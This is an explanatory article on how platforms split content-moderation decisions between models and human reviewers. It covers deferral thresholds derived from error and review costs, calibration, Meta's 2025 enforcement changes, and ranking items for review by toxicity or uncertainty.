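# Deciding which content moderation items a model handles and which go to people: learning to defer and conditional delegation

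## How moderation work is divided between models and people

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images, videos and advertisements may stay on an online platform under its rules. On early internet forums, human moderators read everything, but large platforms have too much content for that. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

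Machine-learning models therefore make most of the decisions, and human reviewers make the rest. Models are fast but often misread sarcasm and local slang. Reviewers understand context better, but there are few of them. A platform has to decide which items a model settles alone and which it defers, or passes to a reviewer. The simplest method is a cut-off on the model's score. Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, in which the model learns where its reviewers are strong and weak, or people write rules for where the model may act. The question for each is how much it improves on the cut-off.

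### The path of one post

Suppose someone posts a photograph with a caption that could be a threat or a joke. A model gives the post a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the post is to be toxic or to break a rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), separate enforcement software then uses the model's prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team.

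Lykouris and Weng split what happens next into three decisions:

- whether to keep the post up or remove it (classification);
- whether to defer it to a reviewer (admission);
- which of the waiting posts the next free reviewer sees (scheduling).

A deferred post may be visible or hidden while it waits for review. If the caption is a real threat and stays up for six hours in the queue, it does its harm before the reviewer decides. At Meta, a borderline post that a classifier has already removed may still go to review, depending on its type, its views so far and its score.

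*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool that Facebook built to simulate its review system, gives the fullest public description of how items wait for human review. Each review task, or "job", begins when a user reports something, when a classifier flags it, or when the system splits an existing job, for example by turning a report about a whole page into separate jobs for its posts. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. The system sorts jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation, and reviewers work only on jobs for which they have the skills. Within a queue, jobs with a higher "review value" come first. A simple version of that value depends on how many views the post will probably get, how severe the suspected violation is and how long a review takes. Meta (2024) lists similar factors: severity,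 virality and the likelihood of a violation. The reviewer clears the post, acts against it or passes it to a colleague.

The reviewer's decision also becomes training data. Reviewers label only the posts that reach them, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. A model that never defers a certain kind of post therefore gets no corrections on it and can keep making the same mistake.

### Measuring errors when violations are rare

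A model can remove a post that breaks no rule, which is a wrongful removal, or leave up a post that breaks one, which is missed harm. The invented counts below show what happens to 100,000 posts, 200 of which break a rule, when a model removes every post that scores above a single cut-off.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Model keeps | 80 | 99,770 | 99,850 |
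| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The model classifies 99,890 of the 100,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 99.89%. A program that never removed anything would be 99.8% accurate. Both figures are high because harmless posts outnumber violations by about 500 to one. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 120 out of 150, or 80%. Recall, the share of violations that the model catches, is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

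A violation rate of 0.2% is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence on Facebook was 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content and 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity. (Prevalence is the share of all views that are of violating content, which is not quite the share of posts.) Research datasets can have a much higher share of violations. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested review methods on two public collections, where the share of violating items ranged from 13.44% for all personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages down to 0.04% for the rarest kind of cyberbullying.

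Precision depends on the violation rate. Suppose the model in the table keeps the same recall and rate of false alarms, but 100,000 posts contain 10,000 violations instead of 200. Its precision rises from 80% to more than 99%. The choice of model can also depend on the violation rate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as moderators, ranks them by a combined penalty for misses and false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest penalty under most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did better when no more than 5% of the content was harmful.

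Platforms can report high accuracy for automated systems that catch few violations. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish error measures for their automated systems, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected these measures for the second half of 2025. For user-posted content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall of 0.15%. If all three numbers describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke a rule and the automated systems caught roughly one violation in 670. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Trujillo and colleagues found many inconsistencies in how platforms filled in the reports, so the numbers are a poor basis for ranking companies.

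The same number of errors can also look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta states in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its enforcement report gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about eight or nine of every hundred enforcement actions were mistaken. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions. Similarly, the 30 wrongful removals in the table are 0.03% of all posts and 20% of removals.

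If a model is well calibrated, about 800 of every 1,000 posts that it scores at 0.8 break a rule. If only 500 do, a platform that removes posts at that score will be wrong half the time, when it expected to be wrong one time in five. Good calibration isn't enough to make a score useful for choosing what to review. A model that gave every post in the table a score of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one post from another. In the *Safety-Flag* experiments, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered every model's calibration error without changing any predicted labels. Human review helped more in those experiments when a model's confidence was better at separating its wrong predictions from its right ones.

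These measurements hold only for the kind of content they were made on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that new slang and coded hate speech spread faster than people can label examples, and that a system can go out of date without anyone noticing. News can also change the mix of posts. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

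### The two-threshold design

With a single cut-off, the system must decide every post, even when the model's prediction is little better than a guess. The usual remedy is to set two confidence thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps posts that score below the lower one, and defers the rest to people. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar practice, in which software may remove content that is nearly certain to be a violation, and review teams handle less certain cases in order of priority.

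Suppose 100 of the same 100,000 posts score above the upper threshold, and 97 of those are violations. Another 99,300 score below the lower threshold, including 33 violations. The remaining 600 go to reviewers, and 70 of these break a rule. If the reviewers judge all 600 correctly, the platform makes 36 errors (3 wrongful removals and 33 missed violations), compared with 110 under the single cut-off. Reviewers look at 530 harmless posts in the process.

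Moving either threshold changes whom the errors affect. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). In the two-threshold picture, that raises the upper threshold. Wrongful removals fall, and posts that score between the old and new thresholds now go to reviewers or, if the platform does not send them there, stay up. The best place for each threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much each review costs.

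Lykouris and Weng see two weaknesses in the design. First, it relies only on how harmful a post is expected to be, but some kinds of post vary so much that the model makes many mistakes on them even though their average score is far from the borderline. Second, its fixed thresholds don't adjust to the number of posts arriving or reviewers working.

### Advice, deferral and scope set in advance

An alternative to deferring individual items is to have a person decide every case, with the model's estimate as advice. Lykouris and Weng call this augmentation and give health care, bail decisions and the screening of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines as examples. A person is then responsible for every outcome, but people cannot review every post in a feed of billions. The quality of the decisions also depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad.

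With deferral, reviewers see only what the system passes to them. This saves most of the labour, but the choice of items is critical because a confident mistake by the model never reaches a person unless a user reports it or appeals. Choosing well also cut the cost of moderation by 20% to 55% on the two collections that Yang and colleagues studied. They adapted a method that lawyers use in civil litigation to search huge archives for relevant documents, and had a continually retrained model pick the posts for people to label.

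People can also use conditional delegation, in which they specify in advance the kinds of items the model will decide, such as comments that contain a particular insult. Platforms already set coarse boundaries of this sort. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on legally required reports to law enforcement. Such a boundary applies however confident the model is. A threshold depends on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate can be wrong on the same items the model gets wrong.

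### Automated and human decisions in 2025 and 2026

The broadest count comes from the EU, where online platforms must file a "statement of reasons" each time they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over its latest six-month window, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That percentage describes shopping sites more than social media. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which regroups the data by platform, shows that a few marketplaces file most of the statements and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products in a month.

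TikTok automates much more of its moderation. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's report on the company's DSA filing. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. If that precision still held in 2026, more than two million of the automated removals in the first half of the year were mistakes. Worldwide, TikTok took down 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads. Automated systems removed 87% of these, and the company reinstated 8.4 million videos after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

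Percentages like these cover only removals and other restrictions, not the far more numerous posts that stay up. No reviewer ever sees most of those posts, so the percentages understate how much of the sorting is automatic. They also depend on how each company reports its decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all of its statements as non-automated even though it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their transparency reports but labelled none of their individual statements as fully automated.

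Appeals provide an outside check on moderation decisions. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal channels since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all decisions is probably well below 30%.

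### Where language models enter

Until recently the models in this process were mostly classifiers trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Large language models can apply a written policy to a post and explain the result, and Kath and colleagues find them in use at every stage. The models label training data, summarise long threads for reviewers, draft explanations for users and audit past decisions for bias. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for detection, so platforms typically reserve it for posts that a smaller, faster classifier cannot resolve. In the two-threshold design, the classifier then defers posts in the middle band to the language model instead of a reviewer, and the language model may in turn defer to a person.

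Moderation with language models still uses thresholds. *FlexGuard* (2026), a language model built for moderation, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and a platform can set its cut-off at 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement. Scores from language models need the same scrutiny as any others. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which models tuned only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while models further trained on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much.

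Language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The company aimed to replace more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which drew on the same report. Meta says it hands enforcement to a new system only after the system has consistently beaten existing methods in tests. It credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

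Some Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. These accounts can both be true, because a model can beat reviewers on average and still do worse than they do in particular languages or on particular rules. A platform that wants to use its remaining reviewers well needs to know which posts the model handles worse than they do.

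## What wrongful removals, missed harm and reviews cost

A platform should set its two thresholds according to the costs of missed harm, wrongful removals and reviews. It can measure all three in money or in hours of reviewer time, because only their ratios matter.

### The cheapest action for one post

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. Call the cost of missed harm M, the cost of a wrongful removal W and the cost of a review R, and assume that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

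- keeping the post: p × M
- removing it: (1 − p) × W
- deferring it: R

The platform should keep, remove or review each post, depending on which has the lowest expected cost. Suppose missed harm costs 10, a wrongful removal 4 and a review 0.5. A post with a 2% chance of breaking a rule has an expected cost of 0.2 to keep, 3.92 to remove and 0.5 to review, so the platform keeps it. At 30%, the costs are 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, so the platform sends it to a reviewer. At 95%, they are 9.5, 0.2 and 0.5, so the platform removes it.

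Suppose a wrongful removal costs W = 4, a missed harmful post costs M = 10, and p is the probability that a post is harmful. Without reviewers, keeping and removing a post have the same expected cost when p = W / (M + W), which is 4/14, or about 0.29. The platform removes everything above that point, including many posts that are probably harmless, because a miss costs two and a half times as much as a wrongful removal.

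When reviewers are available, the platform uses two thresholds. Keeping a post has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when p is below R / M, or 0.05. Removing it has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when p is above 1 − R / W, or 0.875. The platform defers everything in between to reviewers. A review saves the most when p is 0.29, where keeping or removing the post would each cost about 2.86. If R were higher than that, no post would be worth reviewing. In practice, R includes more than wages, because reviewers make mistakes and, when they are fully booked, each review displaces another.

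Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In moderation, rejecting an input means sending it to a person. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as assigning one cost to an error and another to a rejection, with the system rejecting an input when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of rejecting.

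When both kinds of error cost the same, the platform needs only one cut-off for the model's confidence. If each error costs 10 and a review costs 0.5, the platform should send a post to a reviewer whenever the model's confidence is below 95%. Unequal costs require a different cut-off for each answer. In the main example, the platform should remove a post if the model's confidence that it breaks a rule is 90%, but send it to a reviewer if the model's confidence that it is harmless is 90%.

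*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same rule to a classifier that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. The paper sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction goes to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "warm" prediction when that chance is above 33%.

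Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects. Similarly, a platform can estimate its moderation mistakes by adding up p for every post it keeps and 1 − p for every post it removes. If it removes a thousand posts at a probability of 0.95, about 50 of those removals should be mistakes, and nobody has to label the posts to get this estimate. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities.

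### How the thresholds move

| Case | Missed harm | Wrongful removal | Review | Without reviewers, remove above | With reviewers, defer between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.05 and 0.875 |
| Costlier reviews | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 and 0.50 |
| Very costly reviews | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.29 | never |
| Costlier wrongful removals | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
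| Severe harm | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.005 and 0.875 |
| Mild harm | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.91 | never |

As long as some posts are worth reviewing, the cost of missed harm affects only the lower threshold, the cost of a wrongful removal affects only the upper one, and the cost of a review affects both. For severe harm, a one-in-200 chance that a post is harmful is enough to justify a review. For mild harm, a miss costs less than a review, so the platform does better to leave the post up unless it is nearly certain that the post is harmful.

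A platform's thresholds imply how it weighs these costs, even if it has never discussed them. If it automatically removes posts with at least a 0.95 probability of being violations and sends less certain ones to reviewers, it is acting as if a wrongful removal costs as much as 20 reviews. At 0.99, the figure is 100 reviews. If nobody reviews the less certain posts, a threshold of 0.95 treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation.

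### What poor calibration does

The rule assumes a well-calibrated model. Suppose only 60% of the posts that a model scores at 0.9 break the platform's rules. The platform removes them all at an average cost of 1.6 each, when it could have reviewed them for 0.5 each. Suppose also that 10% of the posts scored at 0.03 break the rules. The platform keeps them all at an average cost of 1.0 each, when a review would again have cost 0.5.

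An underconfident model wastes reviews instead. If posts scored at 0.8 are really violations 95% of the time, the model sends each one to a reviewer at a cost of 0.5, when removing it without review would have an expected cost of 0.2. The waste per post cannot exceed the cost of the review. An overconfident model can do much more damage, because a violation that skips review and stays up costs 10.

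The lower threshold is especially hard to set when the harm is severe, because the model has to distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 1% chance with few violations to learn from. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem. They trained a second model on 1,195 days of data to predict when the river classifier was wrong. It ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it had to estimate risks close to 1%, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. Its total cost was 0.567 review units a day, against 0.416. A better ranking can therefore lead to worse decisions, though this example covers only one river and uses illustrative costs.

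If a model ranks posts well but its probabilities are off, the platform can move the cut-offs. To set the new ones, the platform labels a random sample of posts from each score range and finds the scores at which 5% and 87.5% of posts actually break a rule.

### Where the costs come from

The cost of a review is the easiest of the three to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly rate and priced errors by the customers a business would lose. By these estimates, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. Lost customers are a narrow measure of harm because they leave out people who suffer abuse but stay on the platform.

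The harm from missing a violating post depends on how severe the violation is and how many people will see it. If each view does 0.01 units of harm, missing a post that will get 1,000 more views does 10 units of harm. Missing one that will get 50,000 more does 500, so a post with that reach is worth reviewing even at a 0.1% chance of a violation. Facebook's "review value" also combines expected views with severity.

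A deferred post may also stay visible while it waits for review. If it gets a tenth of its views in that time, the cost of deferring becomes 0.5 + p × 1, and the upper threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.70. Because a violating post does harm while it waits, removing a probable violation immediately can cost less than deferring it.

The harm from a wrongful removal depends on what the user loses and whether they can get it back. Losing one comment matters much less than losing an account that holds years of photographs or that a business uses to reach its customers. A quick, accurate appeal limits the harm. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Facebook and Instagram users who lost accounts by mistake often could appeal only to more AI. If the second system makes the same mistakes as the first, an appeal does little to help.

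Laws can also change the balance between these costs. Germany's NetzDG law let the government fine platforms that failed to remove illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Such fines raise the platform's cost for missed harm but not for wrongful removals, so the cheapest response is to remove more. The DSA's appeal requirements encourage platforms to remove less, because every contested removal takes up staff time.

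### How users value the errors

Researchers can also ask users how bad each error is. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 160 social media users about 40 tweets, half of them hateful, and a fictional platform's decisions on them. The platform judged some tweets correctly and others incorrectly, and deferred the rest to a moderator, who would review them within 24 hours while they stayed visible. Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half of them answered on a scale from 1 to 100. The other half could give any positive number, so someone who felt twice as strongly could give a number twice as large, which is the kind of ratio the cost rule needs.

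The researchers rescaled the open-ended answers so that each participant's largest was 100:

| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Leaves up a harmless tweet | +36.32 |
| Flags a hateful tweet | +18.15 |
| Defers to a moderator | −4.82 |
| Flags a harmless tweet | −16.69 |
| Leaves up a hateful tweet | −28.08 |

By these numbers, missed hate speech is about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongly flagged tweet. It also scored worse on the scale from 1 to 100, at −62.43 against −51.00. Both results contradict the paper's discussion, which says that users mind wrongful flagging more and explains this with the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

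Using the negative values as the three costs in the rule gives a deferral band from 0.17 to 0.71. If correct decisions also receive their positive values, deferral is never the best option, and the platform should remove everything above about 0.53. This is because a correct automatic decision receives a positive value while a deferred tweet receives none, even though the moderator will presumably decide it correctly. That seems a poor way to count, and Lammerts and colleagues themselves put more weight on the version that only penalises errors.

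They tried both versions on three hate-speech classifiers. With credit for correct decisions, the best policy deferred nothing in five of six tests and 4.3% of tweets in the sixth. With penalties only, the best policy deferred 20% to 32% of tweets from the dataset the classifiers were trained on, and accuracy on the remaining tweets rose from about 85% to between 92% and 93%. On tweets from a different dataset, where the classifiers were right only 62% to 64% of the time, the same penalties led it to defer at least 98%, because the classifiers had become confident in wrong answers.

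The survey is weak evidence about removals. Flagged tweets only moved lower in people's feeds, because the pilot had suggested that removal was too controversial, and participants answered as readers, not as people whose posts had been removed. They also disagreed about some of the values. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.92 on missed hate speech, 0.39 on wrongly flagged tweets and −0.31 on deferral, so the value for deferring a tweet to a reviewer is the least certain of the three.

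### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to require more confidence before removing content, which works like an increase in the cost of a wrongful removal, although the company has never published a cost ratio. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented the change as a return to the company's "roots around free expression". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also required several layers of review before some removals. It kept searching for illegal and high-severity content, but relied more on user reports for less severe violations.

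In the main example, raising the upper threshold from 0.875 to 0.95 has the same effect as raising the cost of a wrongful removal from 4 to 10. Waiting for reports is like the mild-harm case in the table, where a missed violation costs too little to be worth looking for.

Meta may also have raised its thresholds because its models were overconfident. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and it switched off the automated systems that made too many. If posts scored at 0.9 were violations only 60% of the time, a higher threshold would have been right even if Meta still weighed wrongful removals against missed harm as it had before. Meta hasn't published the calibration data that would show how much of the change came from correcting overconfident scores and how much from weighing those errors differently.

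Wrongful removals fell, according to Meta, which reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. Social Media Today pointed out that a platform that removes less content will make fewer mistakes.

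Precision is a better test because it measures the share of removals that were correct. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. A rise from 85% to 90% would cut mistakes by a third if the number of removals stayed the same. The US and worldwide figures aren't directly comparable, but the three-quarters fall in US mistakes was probably due in large part to removing less. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta still counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

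The effect on missed harm is harder to read. Meta's reports give these figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how samples are labelled |
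| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the labelling changed during that time, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase was real. Meta attributes part of the first rise to its efforts to avoid mistakes, and the fall in late 2025 to a change in detection, so its enforcement settings had some effect.

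Removals of hate speech fell much further. Meta took action on 5.8 million items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that he did not know why the number had fallen.

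If one or two in ten of those 4.6 million missing removals would have been mistakes, the change spared roughly 0.5 to 0.9 million harmless posts and left up roughly 3.7 to 4.1 million that broke the old rules. That is four to nine violations left up for each wrongful removal avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least four to nine times as bad as a miss. The real ratio may be lower, because Meta switched off its least accurate systems and also loosened its rules on subjects such as gender, so some of those posts no longer counted as violations.

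The looser rules also complicate Meta's main defence, a spokesman's statement that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", reported in eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Prevalence includes only content that the current rules forbid, so it can stay flat while people see more of what the old rules would have banned.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, used its own definitions of abuse to analyse nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta reduced moderation. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Language models classified the comments, and manual checks found them about 79% accurate. That is low for counting something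 so rare, although a constant error rate alone would not produce a fourfold rise. A bigger problem is that the president changed at about the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weaker moderation from that of angrier politics.

The Anti-Defamation League collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that antisemitic comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before February 4 to nearly 30 a day afterwards. This study has the same limitation.

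A system that waits for user reports also depends on how people report content and how the platform responds. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that user reports are less reliable than automated enforcement because people use the reporting tools inconsistently. In an ADL test published in April 2026, Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL researchers reported, according to The Jerusalem Post.

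### Speech and safety on one scale

The best argument for putting wrongful removals and missed harm on one scale is that every threshold already implies a ratio between them, even if the platform doesn't disclose it. Outsiders can only challenge the ratio if the platform publishes it. For instance, the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.91 when there are no reviewers. People who find that too cautious for death threats, or too harsh for mild insults, can propose another.

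One objection to adding up harm across all posts is that a wrongful removal harms the post's author, while a miss harms the people the post threatens or insults. The total can look good even when one group does badly on both counts. Good told the royal commission that Jewish users had complained about Meta's systems removing their posts against antisemitism. The same users could also see more abuse when Meta relaxed its enforcement.

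Such cases also show that "speech" and "safety" are poor names for the two sides. The ADL argues that people who face harassment often withdraw from online spaces, so missed harm also silences people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has criticised automated removals for more than a decade, urged Meta to invest in more languages and cultural knowledge instead of allowing more hateful speech. Better models and reviewers can reduce both wrongful removals and missed harm, whereas moving a threshold reduces one but increases the other.

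The total harm also depends on how errors are distributed. A thousand wrongful removals scattered across a platform are a nuisance to a thousand people, but if they all hit posts in one dialect, they can shut a community out of a debate. A fixed penalty per post treats the two cases alike. Some people also object to automated removal itself. The free-speech group FIRE holds that automated flagging will always produce false positives and that human review is therefore critical, which amounts to adding a penalty for any removal that no person has checked.

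A platform can try to avoid weighing mistaken removals against missed harm by setting a limit, for example that no more than 5% of automated removals may be mistakes, and then catching as much harm as it can within that limit. The limit still implies a tradeoff, which changes with the mix of posts. The platform might give up two correct removals to avoid one mistake in a quiet week, and ten during a wave of abuse. Limits are easier to explain to users and to audit from a sample of removals, but explicit weights are more useful for choosing what to review under a single rule, where the harms are similar enough to compare. Comparing a missed threat with a wrongly deleted joke requires a value judgment that neither method provides.

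## Ranking items for review by toxicity or by uncertainty

A pair of thresholds determines which posts are worth reviewing, but reviewers may not have time for all of them. If 600 posts fall between the thresholds and reviewers can handle 200, the platform has to rank them. Two common methods use only the toxicity score p. Toxicity ranking picks the posts with the highest p. Uncertainty ranking picks those with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

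### How the two lists differ

Suppose a model removes every comment that scores above 0.5 and keeps the rest, unless a reviewer decides otherwise. These eight comments are invented:

| Comment | p | p(1 − p) | Breaks a rule? | Model's decision without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | Yes | Correct removal |
| B | 0.92 | 0.07 | No | Wrongful removal |
| C | 0.85 | 0.13 | Yes | Correct removal |
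| D | 0.60 | 0.24 | No | Wrongful removal |
| E | 0.48 | 0.25 | Yes | Missed harm |
| F | 0.35 | 0.23 | No | Correctly kept |
| G | 0.10 | 0.09 | No | Correctly kept |
| H | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes | Missed harm |

With three review slots, ranking by toxicity sends A, B and C to reviewers, who correct one error, the wrongful removal of B. Ranking by uncertainty sends them D, E and F, and they correct two errors, a wrongful removal and a missed violation. Ranking by toxicity can't catch missed violations with so few slots, because the model would have removed A, B and C without review.

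With five slots, toxicity ranking does better. It picks A to E and corrects three errors, while uncertainty ranking adds C and G and still corrects only two. Both methods do badly on H, a violation that the model is confident is harmless, ranking it last in one list and seventh in the other.

Uncertainty ranking is a version of the two-threshold design in which the thresholds are equally far from 0.5 and the platform adjusts them until the band between them holds as many posts as reviewers can take. If the scores are well calibrated and both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is the best use of the review slots. The model's chance of being wrong about a post is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which ranks posts in the same order as p(1 − p).

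Ranking by toxicity makes more sense on a platform that removes nothing without a reviewer's approval. Every unreviewed post stays up, so the chance that skipping a post is a mistake is p, the probability that it is toxic. Neither ranking method accounts for how many people will see a post.

### The 2021 benchmark

Kivlichan, Lin and two colleagues at Google and its Jigsaw unit ran the first large comparison of the two rankings in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They trained models on comments written on Wikipedia discussion pages between 2004 and 2015, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments written on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The news-site test simulates distribution shift on a real platform.

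All the models were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers compared five ways of getting a probability from it:

- **Plain BERT** uses the model's ordinary output.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results.
- **A deep ensemble** averages ten separately trained models.
- **SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes the network so that it is less confident about text unlike its training data.
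- **An SNGP ensemble** averages several SNGP models.

The last four are meant to capture uncertainty from the limits of the model as well as from the ambiguity of the comment. If half the models in an ensemble score a comment at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the comment goes to the top of the uncertainty list, even though any one of those scores alone would have counted as confident.

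For each method, the researchers sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated reviewer, by toxicity or by uncertainty. They measured the results with **review efficiency**, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. It is linked to the accuracy of the whole system by a simple formula:

combined accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency

Suppose a model is right about 92% of comments, reviewers see 5% of them, and 40% of the reviewed comments are model errors. Combined accuracy is 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.94. Out of 10,000 comments, reviewers look at 500, correct 200 of the model's 800 errors and confirm 300 decisions that were already right. If the 500 comments were chosen at random, reviewers would correct only about 40 errors, for a combined accuracy of 0.924. If all 500 were model errors, combined accuracy would be 0.97.

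The researchers also calculated a combined AUROC, which includes the reviewer's corrections. For a model alone, AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a single cut-off, and a model can't do well on it by calling everything harmless.

### What uncertainty ranking gained

Uncertainty ranking raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, the combined AUROC by about 0.01, and a related measure based on precision and recall by about 0.05. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty ranking improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review share tested.

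The effect on combined accuracy depends on what share of comments people can review. A 30-point gain in review efficiency adds 1.5 points to combined accuracy when reviewers see 5% of comments, and 0.3 points when they see 1%.

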